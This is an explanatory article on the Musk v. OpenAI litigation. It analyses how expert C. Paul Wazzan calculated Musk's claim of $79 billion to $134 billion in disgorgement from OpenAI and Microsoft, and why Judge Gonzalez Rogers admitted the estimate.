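# Musk v. OpenAI: the damages claim of up to $134 billion and the expert who calculated it

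## The lawsuit and the legal basis for claiming OpenAI's gains

Elon Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in August 2024 against OpenAI, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and its largest backer, Microsoft. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He alleged that Altman and Brockman promised him it would stay a charity and then built a business out of it. In January 2026 he asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to make OpenAI and Microsoft give up between $79 billion and $134 billion in "wrongful gains", an estimate that the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan had calculated for him. In March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the estimate go to trial. Musk renounced any personal share of the money in April and lost the case in May.

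### Musk's donations and OpenAI's turn to profit

Gonzalez Rogers set out the history, most of which neither side disputes, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded the OpenAI nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do), and they agreed that OpenAI would not exist for "the private gain of any person". Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

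Musk's $38 million included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. By his own account, he supplied 60% of the early seed funding. The court's order gives the $38 million total, though Fortune (2025) had earlier put his gifts at around $45 million. All of the money reached OpenAI through intermediaries. While the nonprofit waited for its tax exemption, Musk gave through YC.org, a charity that acted as its sponsor, and later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but permanently gives up ownership of the money, and can then only advise the fund on which charity should get it.

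By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". In September he lost patience and wrote that he would stop paying until the others committed themselves, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". But that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

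Musk left the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent. In March 2019 OpenAI announced the OpenAI for-profit, at first a partnership that capped investors' returns. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another $750 million in late 2024.

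On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which rearranged its ownership and turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, did not object. The nonprofit kept a little more than a quarter of the company, according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. Microsoft held 27%. *Musk wants up to $134B in OpenAI lawsuit, despite $700B fortune* gives a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. Musk's claim is on the value of the nonprofit's and Microsoft's stakes.

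### The claims that survived in January 2026

Musk began with 26 claims. In OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the company asked the judge to decide the four that then remained against it without a trial, which a court may do when the two sides have no real dispute of fact. She refused on 15 January 2026, so all four survived:

- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk says he attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so the claim depends on whether he really attached them.
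- **Fraud.** Altman and Brockman allegedly reassured Musk in late 2017 and early 2018 while they planned the opposite.
- **Constructive fraud.** This is misleading conduct by someone who owes a special duty of loyalty. Musk derives the duty from the alleged trust, so the claim needs the trust to exist.
- **Unjust enrichment.** OpenAI allegedly received a benefit at Musk's expense, under an implied agreement, and kept it after breaking the agreement.

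One claim against Microsoft survived, for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, which means knowingly helping OpenAI betray its obligations to its donors. The evidence included an early 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine they had paid for an open project so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers threw out a separate unjust enrichment claim because Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly, but she held that he could still seek Microsoft's gains as a remedy for the aiding and abetting.

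Surviving summary judgment meant only that a reasonable jury could find for Musk. The judge left open several disputes that could defeat his case, above all whether he had sued in time. California allows three years to sue for fraud and two for this kind of unjust enrichment, counting from when the claimant discovered the wrong or should have. Musk said he discovered it in 2023. OpenAI pointed to his testimony that he suspected a swindle in 2017, and to the term sheet for the for-profit that Altman sent him in 2018. Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of trial Musk had narrowed his case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

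### Disgorgement

Musk chose disgorgement, a remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up what he gained from the wrong even if the victim lost far less. Suppose a donor gives a charity $1,000 for blankets. The charity's manager adds $3,000 of his own, buys a painting for $4,000 and sells it for $44,000. A refund would give the donor $1,000, and compensation would give him about the same, because that is all he lost. Either way, the manager keeps a $40,000 profit and has a strong incentive to do it again.

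Under disgorgement, the court works out how much of the $40,000 profit came from misusing the gift. If it divides the profit in proportion to the money contributed, the gift accounts for a quarter, or $10,000, which is ten times the donation. But the manager might show that most of the profit came from his skill at spotting undervalued paintings, and the donor might answer that he could not have bought the painting without her $1,000. Both sides agree on the size of the profit and dispute only how much of it to attribute to the gift.

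The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Section 51 sets the amount a wrongdoer must give up as "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong", a rule Gonzalez Rogers quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). A comment to the section defines that profit as the net increase in the wrongdoer's assets, to the extent that the increase comes from the wrong, so the defendant keeps gains from other sources.

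The rule also applies to those who help someone breach a duty. In *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), a company's founders had violated their duties to the plaintiff, and the defendants had helped them and bought stock in the company. A California appeals court held that the defendants could be required to hand over their profit on the stock. Microsoft would be in a similar position if Musk could prove that it knew of a breach and helped.

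A refund of Musk's donations would have come to about $38 million, while his claim to OpenAI's gains was for up to $134 billion. His lawyers argued before trial that he should receive the gains because ordinary damages could not make up for what they called the "unauthorized use of his charitable contributions".

### What Musk asked for on 16 January 2026

Musk filed his notice of remedies the day after the summary judgment ruling. Using Wazzan's figures, he sought $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to *The Trial of the Century* on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The combined range was $78.8 billion to $134.49 billion, which newspapers rounded to $79 billion and $134 billion. Musk named no sum for Altman or Brockman, though both were defendants.

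Musk also reserved the right to seek punitive damages, an extra sum to punish deliberate wrongdoing, on top of the gains. He left open the possibility of an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) later quoted the sentence he relied on for this, which said he planned to seek "appropriate equitable relief from the Court, including an injunction", after the trial. He did not describe the injunction. When OpenAI's lawyers asked him to, he declined, according to the response that OpenAI (2026) filed in April. According to the same response, the judge asked at the pretrial conference in March whether the remedy was identical for all four claims, and Musk's lawyer confirmed that it was. In practice, the case was therefore about money, and the claim for money depended on Wazzan's calculation.

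### Donor or investor

Musk's lawyers justified claiming up to 3,500 times his original gift by comparing him to an early investor in a startup. Such an investor can make gains "many orders of magnitude greater than the investor’s initial investment", they wrote in the notice, as quoted by The American Bazaar. They argued that the wrongful gains were likewise much larger than what Musk had put in. They also counted his non-cash contributions. In his complaint, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk opposes OpenAI’s attempt to exclude Musk’s damages expert Dr. Wazzan* (2026), Musk claims credit for lending the venture his name, giving it his time and recruiting its top scientists.

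OpenAI and Microsoft answered that Musk had never been an investor. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) said Wazzan was estimating an "economic interest" in the nonprofit that Musk "does not have, but would like to have". Unlike a shareholder in a startup, a donor to a charity owns no part of what it becomes. The defendants also calculated that Musk was asking for as much as 2,900 times what he had contributed, a multiple that fits the top of the damages range for OpenAI alone.

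The record supports the defendants on the facts. Musk gave through channels that made his gifts irrevocable. In March 2019, on the day OpenAI announced the for-profit, he asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". His angry 2017 email also supports them, because in it he complained that the others might use his donations as startup money. When the defendants' lawyers questioned Wazzan under oath before trial, he conceded that he knew of nothing to suggest Musk was counting on a financial return from his gifts, according to a passage from OpenAI's filing reproduced in Briefly's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*.

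A claimant can win disgorgement without having expected a profit, so the concession does less damage than it seems to. The donor of the blankets expected no profit either. OpenAI made a similar argument at summary judgment, saying the unjust enrichment claim must fail because Musk never expected anyone to pay him. Gonzalez Rogers rejected it. She held that the expectation of payment matters when people sue for the value of services they have performed, which Musk was not doing. His charitable trust claim even requires him to have been a donor, because if he had bought shares, there would have been no charitable gift for OpenAI to misuse.

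The investor comparison is still weak. It helps explain how a small sum can grow into a huge one, but it doesn't entitle Musk to the growth. An actual investor would have negotiated a specific percentage in 2015, which would have shrunk as later backers put in billions. Musk negotiated no percentage, so someone had to construct one for him later.

Musk had to show a wrong, a profit, and a link between them. Section 51 covers profit attributable to the *wrong*, but in his report Wazzan set out to measure the part of the defendants' profit that could "fairly be attributed to Mr. Musk’s Contributions". The two amounts match only if the wrong consisted of putting those contributions to commercial use and the profits came from that use. Musk's side took this view. But OpenAI's staff and $13.75 billion of Microsoft's money also went into the company's value, and a jury could have found a breach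 without tracing most of that value to the breach.

Musk's right to sue also did not establish a right to keep the proceeds. Gonzalez Rogers relied on *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 case about an endowed chair in heart surgery, to show that a donor can enforce a charitable trust in California. The court in that case let the donor sue when the university failed to appoint someone qualified. But under the terms of the gift, if the university broke the conditions, the money would go to another medical school rather than back to the donor. In January 2026 Musk was asking for the gains for himself, but he dropped that demand in April.

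### C. Paul Wazzan

Wazzan was Musk's only damages expert. He has a doctorate and works as an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, where he specializes in valuation and in calculating damages for large commercial disputes. According to his professional biography, he has given nearly 100 depositions and testified at trial more than a dozen times. He is also a venture capitalist whose firm has provided seed funding to technology startups.

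The defendants attacked Wazzan's method at length but never his qualifications, and Gonzalez Rogers counted both his academic work and his startup investing in his favour. Experience in seed investing helps in judging what early money and a well-known backer are worth to a young company. Wazzan had to estimate how much of a charity's value one donor created, and that experience is less obviously useful there.

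## How the $79 billion to $134 billion was calculated

Wazzan multiplied three numbers. He started with the value of the OpenAI for-profit, took the share of it that the OpenAI nonprofit owns, and then took the attribution share, the 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, an analysis by a legal technology company, goes through the steps in that order. At the low end they give:

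$500 billion × 26.2% × 50% = $65.5 billion

This matches the low figure for OpenAI in Musk's January notice. Wazzan then added at least $13.3 billion from a similar calculation for Microsoft. Musk's lawyers used the same ranges in their pretrial statement in late February, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unofficial guide to the court record.

### The value of OpenAI and the nonprofit's stake

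The $500 billion is a valuation of the whole for-profit company from autumn 2025. The Information's *What OpenAI Could Owe Elon Musk* links Wazzan's estimate to this valuation, and Ithildin traces it to two court documents and dates it to the October recapitalization. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so Wazzan had no daily market price.

Because he used a current value, his starting point reflects everything that happened after Musk left the board in 2018, such as the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's investments. The claim therefore also rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation. If investors had valued the company at $490 billion instead of $500 billion, the low figure would have been $1.31 billion lower.

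The second number, 26.2%, is the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit, according to OpenAI's reply brief. At a $500 billion valuation, the stake is worth $131 billion. The blog post *Musk v. Altman* (2026) rounds the stake to 26% and values it at about $130 billion.

Multiplying by 26.2% excludes the stakes held by Microsoft, other investors and employees. When the defendants complained that Wazzan had ignored OpenAI's staff, Musk's lawyers answered that he had accounted for them at this step by valuing the investment vehicle that holds the employees' stake.

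This step is easy to miss in short descriptions of the estimate. Even Gonzalez Rogers, in the March order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, described the 50% to 75% as a share of "OpenAI's value". Wazzan's low figure for OpenAI is half of the nonprofit's stake, or 13.1% of the company. Half of the whole company would have been $250 billion.

### The four factors behind the attribution share

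The $131 billion can be calculated from OpenAI's valuation and a list of its shareholders, but the attribution share was Wazzan's own estimate. According to Briefly, Musk's lawyers had contacted his consulting firm only three months before he submitted his opinions. He testified that he found the facts of the case "pretty unique". He chose four factors, three of which have a percentage.

Wazzan first looked at Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left the board. Musk's notice put this at about 60% of the early seed funding, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026). Wazzan counted donations up to Musk's departure as seed funding and treated them as more important than donations to an "established" organization. Similarly, a dollar of venture capital usually buys a bigger share of a company at the start than it does later,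 because a new company is more likely to fail.

Musk's notice presents the 60% alongside his total of $38 million, but the two numbers cover slightly different periods. Besides the quarterly payments, the total includes four Tesla cars for key employees, according to Darrow, and the office rent that Musk kept paying until 2020. If he paid the rent at an even rate, about $8 million of the $38 million came after he left the board, and his seed funding by Wazzan's definition was closer to $30 million.

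Wazzan's second factor was the equity in a 2017 cap table, a table showing who owns what share of a company. This one was "pro forma", meaning that it showed who would own what if the founders went ahead with a new for-profit company they were discussing. Briefly gives Musk's proposed stake as 51.2%. Musk's lawyers attributed the table to Brockman and Sutskever and used it as evidence of how his co-founders saw his contribution. Wazzan called the equity stakes "particularly relevant". The founders never agreed on the split, which assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in the new company.

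For the third factor, Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI, the AI company Musk founded to compete with OpenAI. He observed in his report that Musk usually holds a big stake in companies he helps to found and takes an active part in. He listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the one in xAI, which was the largest. He had no access to xAI's ownership records, according to Briefly, and relied on press reports that put Musk's stake at 53%. The reasoning is that if Musk owns about half of an AI company he founded as a business, half may be a reasonable estimate of what he contributed to an AI company he co-founded as a charity.

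The last factor was everything Musk gave besides money. His lawyers said he had recruited key employees, introduced the founders to business contacts, taught them how to run a startup and lent the project his reputation. He claimed credit for recruiting, among others, Sutskever, who became one of OpenAI's leading scientists, and the researcher Durk Kingma. Wazzan testified that such contributions were "very valuable", but he did not assign them a percentage or dollar value.

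| Factor | Percentage | Source of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of early donations | about 60% | Musk's notice of remedies |
| His proposed equity in 2017 | 51.2% | Pro forma cap table |
| His stake in xAI | 53% | Press reports |
| Nonmonetary contributions | none given | none |

Wazzan had no formula for turning the four factors into a range. He testified that he took the monetary and nonmonetary contributions "as a whole" and "came up with a range". The low end of 50% makes sense because it is just below the smallest of the three percentages. Their simple average is about 55%, which would have given an OpenAI figure of $71.7 billion.

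The high end of 75% is harder to explain because it is 15 points above the largest percentage. If the calculation starts with the 60% of the money that Musk gave, his recruiting, advice and reputation have to account for the other 15 points. With the nonprofit's stake at $131 billion, those points are worth $19.65 billion, and they come from the one factor that Wazzan did not measure.

The factors also overlap somewhat. A founder's equity usually rewards work and reputation as well as cash, so the 51.2% and the 53% may already include contributions that the fourth factor covers. Musk's lawyers described the factors as distinct but "mutually reinforcing". They could be right that several rough indicators pointing to about half are more convincing than one, but that argument supports a figure near 50% much better than it supports 75%.

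### The unexplained part of the high figure

Raising the attribution share from 50% to 75% should raise the OpenAI figure by half, to $98.25 billion. Musk's notice gives $109.43 billion, $11.18 billion more. If Wazzan used a 75% share for the top of the range, he must have valued the nonprofit's stake at about $145.9 billion instead of $131 billion. Neither Gonzalez Rogers's order nor the defendants' reply brief explains the extra $14.9 billion.

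He could have kept the nonprofit's share at 26.2% and valued OpenAI at about $557 billion, or kept the $500 billion valuation and raised the nonprofit's share to about 29.2%.

The nonprofit's share could be larger because it has a warrant, a right to receive more equity. According to *Musk v. Altman*, the nonprofit gets this equity if the company's share price rises tenfold over fifteen years. The warrant might be worth nothing or a great deal, so an economist could reasonably leave it out of a low estimate and include it in a high one. But this is a guess, because neither the order nor the reply brief mentions the warrant.

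### Microsoft's gains

The nonprofit's 26.2% does not include any of Microsoft's shares, so Wazzan needed another way to connect Musk's donations to Microsoft's profits. He assumed that part of Microsoft's stake in the for-profit should flow back to the nonprofit, according to the defendants' account in Briefly, and he set that part equal to the nonprofit's own percentage of the company. He then applied the attribution share to the result:

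Microsoft's gain × 26.2% × attribution share = Microsoft's wrongful gains

For every $100 Microsoft gained, $26.20 would go back to the nonprofit, and Wazzan would credit Musk with $13.10 to $19.65 of that amount. The defendants called this double-counting.

Dividing the low figure of $13.30 billion by 50% and then by 26.2% gives about $101.5 billion for Microsoft's gain. This estimate is reconstructed from the published totals, and neither Musk nor Wazzan is known to have stated it.

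Microsoft's 27% stake in the for-profit was worth about $135 billion at a $500 billion valuation. Subtracting the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested leaves about $121 billion, which is $20 billion more than the reconstructed gain. Wazzan may have deducted other costs or valued the stake differently.

The high figure for Microsoft has the same problem as the one for OpenAI. At an attribution share of 75%, a gain of $101.5 billion produces $19.95 billion, but Musk's notice gives $25.06 billion. Microsoft's gain would have to be about $127.5 billion to reach that number with the 26.2% unchanged.

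Neither a higher valuation of OpenAI nor a larger nonprofit share explains both high figures on its own. If Wazzan valued OpenAI at $557 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $15 billion more, and the Microsoft figure would be roughly $23 billion. If he instead raised the nonprofit's share to 29.2%, the Microsoft figure would be about $22.2 billion. Both results are below his high figure of $25.06 billion, so he probably also used a larger estimate of Microsoft's own gain at the high end.

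### How much depends on the attribution share

With the nonprofit's stake fixed at $131 billion, each percentage point attributed to Musk changes the OpenAI figure by $1.31 billion, about 34 times his total donations. Each point also changes the Microsoft figure by about $0.27 billion.

At the pretrial hearing in March, Musk's lawyer mentioned the estimate that Musk was responsible for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's success, and Gonzalez Rogers interjected "or 2%", according to The Information. The table below shows the damages that 2% and several other percentages would produce. Every row uses the low-end inputs of $131 billion for the nonprofit's stake and the reconstructed $101.5 billion for Microsoft's gain.

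| Attribution share | OpenAI | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.62 billion | $0.53 billion | $3.15 billion |
| 25% | $32.75 billion | $6.65 billion | $39.40 billion |
| 50% | $65.50 billion | $13.30 billion | $78.80 billion |
| 60% | $78.60 billion | $15.96 billion | $94.56 billion |
| 75% | $98.25 billion | $19.95 billion | $118.20 billion |

Even with an attribution share of 2%, the OpenAI figure would be 2% of $131 billion, or about 69 times what Musk gave. Most of that growth comes from the size of the company. But the attribution share determines whether the claim is for a few billion dollars or for more than half of what the nonprofit owns.

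In the bottom row, raising the percentage from 50% to 75% increases the total from $78.8 billion to $118.2 billion. The remaining $16.3 billion of the $134.49 billion must come from the larger values that Wazzan used at the high end for the nonprofit's stake and Microsoft's gain. At that amount, Musk's combined claim was slightly larger than the nonprofit's entire stake at the $500 billion valuation.

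### The 2,900-fold and 3,500-fold returns

Reports of the claim give two different multiples of Musk's donations because some count only the figure for OpenAI and others add Microsoft's. The high figure for OpenAI, $109.43 billion, is about 2,880 times Musk's $38 million in donations, which rounds to 2,900. Adding Microsoft's $25.06 billion brings the total to $134.49 billion, or about 3,540 times the donations. *Musk wants up to $134B in OpenAI lawsuit, despite $700B fortune* gives this as a 3,500-fold return. At the low end, the multiples are about 1,720 for OpenAI alone and 2,070 for both companies.

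All four multiples depend on how much Musk gave. *Musk v. Altman* lists his contribution as $44 million, which would reduce the highest multiple to about 3,060. But Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that Musk testified at the trial, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

Musk's $38 million in donations affects Wazzan's three-step formula only through his 60% share of the early funding, so if every early donor had given ten times as much, that factor would have stayed the same. A refund would be based on the dollars he gave. Darrow calculated that repaying $38 million with interest at 7% a year, California's default rate for claims of this kind, would come to about $61.3 million with simple interest, or $69.2 million with interest compounded annually. Wazzan's lowest figure for OpenAI is more than 900 times the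 larger amount.

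## The defendants' objections and the judge's ruling on the estimate

On 16 January 2026, the day Musk filed his notice of remedies, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the estimate out of the trial by excluding four of Wazzan's opinions. The third opinion was the attribution share of 50% to 75%, and opinions four to six applied it to OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) quotes the companies' lawyers, who called Wazzan's method "made up" and the outcome "implausible on its face". Musk opposed the motion, the defendants replied on 6 February, and Microsoft filed a separate motion. Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing on 13 March and denied both motions on 25 March.

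### What Rule 702 requires

Most witnesses can testify only to what they saw, heard or did. Experts can give opinions, and jurors may believe them because of their credentials. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore requires the judge to check an expert's opinion before jurors hear it. The expert must be qualified, have enough facts, use a reliable method and apply it reliably, and the opinion must help to decide the case. Lawyers call a request to exclude an expert a Daubert motion, after the 1993 Supreme Court case that gave judges this responsibility.

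A judge may not admit an expert's testimony unless the side offering it shows that it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. A 2023 amendment to the rule emphasized this burden, as a federal court noted in *Howard v. Tanium, Inc.*

Musk's lawyers wanted the judge to apply a gentler test, with a "liberal thrust" in favour of admission, and to exclude only "junk science" or "nonsense opinions". The phrase "liberal thrust" came from a 2014 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the court in Oakland. But in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025) the Ninth Circuit had rejected that reading of its earlier decision. It said there was no presumption of admission and held that a trial judge cannot leave the gatekeeping to the jury. In OpenAI's reply brief, which Microsoft's lawyers also signed, the defendants complained that Musk had ignored *Engilis* even though they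 had cited it several times.

The defendants were right about the law, but this helped them little. In her 25 March order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers cited *Engilis* only for the point that judges may examine an expert's reasoning. She did not mention a presumption or say which side had the burden of proof. She wrote that the issue was whether Wazzan's method was *unreliable*, whereas under *Engilis* Musk had to show that it was reliable, a difference that could decide a close case.

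### The choice of factors

Wazzan admitted in his pretrial deposition that "you wouldn't find" his third step in a textbook. The defendants said he had never explained why he chose his four factors and left out others. Musk's lawyers answered that Wazzan had followed "well-accepted finance principles" and that the defendants should have named anything they thought he had missed.

The defendants' main example was that Wazzan used Musk's stake in xAI but none of his smaller stakes in other companies. Musk's lawyers argued that founding an AI startup was more relevant than his role at an electric car company. The defendants replied that this explanation came from the lawyers, not Wazzan, who did not know how much Musk had invested in xAI or whether he had an executive role there. The size of the investment matters because if Musk paid for about half of xAI, his 53% stake reflects what he bought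 and is poor evidence of how much value a founder's help adds.

Wazzan also cited no study to support valuing early donations more than later ones. When the defendants' lawyers asked him at what point OpenAI had become "established" enough for donations to matter less, he said it was "sort of a continuum".

The defendants cited Gonzalez Rogers's own 2022 ruling on a similar problem in an antitrust case against Apple. She had excluded an economist's estimate of the commission Apple would have charged app developers without its alleged monopoly, because he had "cherry-picked from a few data points" and had no equation or analysis to support his number.

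She was more lenient with Wazzan. She thought he had drawn on financial literature and his own experience, and that the valuation of startups and the facts of Musk's case were both unusual enough to justify a new method. She cited a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision, *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, in which the court accepted that experts in uncertain fields regularly come up with novel hypotheses. She held that cherry-picking affects how far a jury should believe testimony, not whether it may hear it. She did not mention the Apple ruling.

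A new method was reasonable, because economists have no standard way to measure one donor's share of a charity's value. But the complaint about xAI is still a good criticism of the estimate, since any of the other four stakes Wazzan listed would have given a lower percentage. Nobody can tell how far a lower percentage would have moved the range, because Wazzan had no formula.

### The missing weights

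The defendants called the attribution share a "black box". Wazzan had listed the inputs and the result but had not disclosed how much each factor counted. When their lawyers asked how much of the 50% to 75% came from Musk's donations, he answered, "All of it". They asked whether that left nothing for the nonmonetary contributions, and he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He later said that separating the two would be a "different analysis", which he could not do reliably "on the fly".

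Musk's lawyers said that Wazzan had set out his analysis of each factor in detail. The defendants responded with *Blockchain Innovation v. Franklin Resources* (2024), which Musk's lawyers had themselves cited. In that case, the court excluded a valuation expert who gave no basis for the weights he assigned to qualitative factors. The defendants also quoted a second Apple ruling by Gonzalez Rogers, from October 2025, on the problem of a method that "cannot be tested or replicated".

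The judge addressed the objection in one sentence. She wrote that Wazzan's report "describes why each factor is relevant and how they lead to" the range, but she did not explain how they lead to it.

This objection weakens the estimate the most. Another economist given the same four factors might average the three percentages and get 55%, rely on the cap table and say 51%, or decide that none of the percentages measures a donor's contribution and say 20%. Wazzan's method offers no way to show that any of these answers is wrong. In the claim against OpenAI alone, the difference between 20% and 55% is almost $46 billion.

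### Credit for everyone else

Wazzan wrote in his report that it was "necessary" to compare Musk's contributions with those of other people, but he gave a percentage only for Musk. He testified that he had not worked out shares for Altman, Brockman or Sutskever, or for the other donors and the employees. "The other guys would reside in the piece that's left over," he said, and he could not name all of them. He credited Musk with recruiting Durk Kingma, but at his deposition he did not know who Kingma was. He also could not say whether Sutskever's work was worth more to OpenAI than Musk's help in recruiting him.

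At the top of Wazzan's range, Musk's share is 75%, which leaves 25% for everyone else. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever divided that equally and nobody else had contributed anything, each would get about 8.3%, a ninth of Musk's share.

Musk's lawyers replied that Wazzan had made the comparison. They called his percentage for money "inherently comparative" because it measured Musk's donations against everyone's. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the record contradicted the defendants and cited four paragraphs of Wazzan's report. At least two of those paragraphs concern early donations, where the percentage does compare Musk with others, since if he gave 60% of the money, others gave 40%. The defendants' criticism holds for research, recruiting and management, because Wazzan gave no percentage for anyone, including Musk.

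The lawyers' answer that Wazzan had valued employees' shares in his second step was also incomplete. The value of those shares measures only what OpenAI paid its staff in equity, which may be far less than the value the staff created. The researchers who built ChatGPT made every share more valuable, including the nonprofit's, and Wazzan then credited at least half of the nonprofit's stake to Musk. Wazzan also accepted that employees had added to the nonprofit's value before 2019, when the for-profit did not yet exist, but he did not calculate how much.

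### The 2017 cap table

Musk did not dispute that the founders never agreed on the cap table, but his lawyers offered it as the co-founders' view of his contribution. The defendants pointed out that Musk had no evidence that Altman agreed, and that Wazzan himself had testified that each founder had a "different perspective" on what Musk contributed.

The defendants' better argument concerned the $100 million that Musk was supposed to invest in the new company. He never invested it, and it is more than two and a half times what he gave OpenAI in total. He was also supposed to become much more involved in OpenAI, but he left. Musk's lawyers noted that the table assumed investments by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever too. The defendants replied that those three were getting smaller stakes because they were putting in less money.

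As a fallback, Musk's lawyers argued that Wazzan could still testify about the value of Musk's contributions if the judge found the cap table and the xAI stake too weak. Without those two factors, however, Wazzan would have had only one percentage, Musk's 60% share of early donations, and a list of other help he had not measured. The defendants said the method needed all four factors.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the proposed stake as one of the four factors that adequately explained the range, so she did not need the fallback. She did not discuss the $100 million, which leaves the criticism unanswered. A price that Musk declined to pay is weak evidence of what his earlier, smaller gifts were worth. At most, the table shows that two co-founders were willing to let him own about half of a company if he provided most of the money.

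### Causation and the split between claims

The defendants also said that Wazzan had treated every gain since the creation of the for-profit as wrongful, without connecting the gains to any wrongful act, and had offered no way to divide the total among Musk's claims or contributions. Musk's lawyers conceded that Wazzan had no framework for dividing the total, but said his opinions "would still be helpful" to jurors who had to divide it.

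Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk on both points. A damages expert may assume liability and calculate what the defendants would owe, because the jury decides liability from other evidence. Witnesses to the facts often provide the proof of causation as well. If jurors found for Musk on only some of his claims, they could accept "part, all, or none" of Wazzan's testimony.

Damages experts normally assume liability, since they would otherwise have to prove the whole case themselves. But that assumption doesn't help jurors calculate damages after a partial verdict. If the jury had accepted only the fraud claim, which Musk was still pursuing in March, and found that Altman and Brockman deceived him in late 2017 and early 2018, the deception could have produced only the money he gave afterwards, which was mostly rent. Wazzan considered later gifts less valuable than early ones but never said by how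 much, so the jurors would have had to come up with a discount themselves.

### Microsoft's objections

The only claim left against Microsoft was for aiding and abetting, yet Wazzan calculated the company's gains without analysing how its conduct had produced them. He testified that this analysis was "not necessary" because he had assumed liability. The defendants argued that a helper is liable only for harm to which its help contributed, and that Wazzan therefore had to separate the gains that came from Microsoft's own misconduct from the rest.

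Gonzalez Rogers rejected this because aiding and abetting is a form of secondary liability, which makes the helper liable for what the main wrongdoer did. For example, someone who lends a burglar a van, knowing what it is for, is liable for the burglary, not just for lending the van. She agreed with the defendants that the help must have contributed to the harm, and quoted the same legal commentary they had. But she left the jury to decide whether Microsoft's investments had contributed, and allowed Wazzan to assume that they had.

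Both sides also relied on *American Master Lease v. Idanta*, the California case on helpers' profits. The defendants stressed that the court had limited the remedy, so that a helper gives up its gains only "to the extent that this increase is attributable to the underlying wrong". Gonzalez Rogers focused on the outcome, which made the helpers' stock profits subject to disgorgement, and she treated Microsoft's investment gains the same way. She added that under that case the parties could use experts to value such gains.

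The judge's reasoning explains why Microsoft might have to give up profits, but not how much. She left the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm. Microsoft had invested four times between 2019 and 2024, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that Musk's notice gave a single range for all its gains. If jurors had blamed Microsoft only for the $10 billion it invested in 2023, they could not have determined the award from that range alone.

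The defendants' other objection was that Wazzan had double counted. Musk's lawyers had described his three steps as an estimate of everything that OpenAI and Microsoft wrongfully gained. The defendants argued that, on that description, the share of the nonprofit's stake credited to Musk was already the whole amount, and Wazzan had no reason to add 26.2% of Microsoft's gains. They also said he had stated this percentage without justifying it.

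The two figures count different shares, because the nonprofit and Microsoft hold separate stakes. Adding part of Microsoft's stake would be correct if that part should have gone to the nonprofit, but Wazzan only assumed that it should have. The size of the nonprofit's stake is also an odd measure of how much Microsoft gained by helping with a breach. The unexplained 26.2% is a more serious flaw than the double counting.

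Gonzalez Rogers put the question off until after the trial. "Musk cannot double recover," she wrote, but for now Wazzan's approach "merely provides options for recovery". She never had to return to the question because the jury found in May that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the claim against Microsoft failed as a result, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

### Why a sceptical judge admitted the estimate

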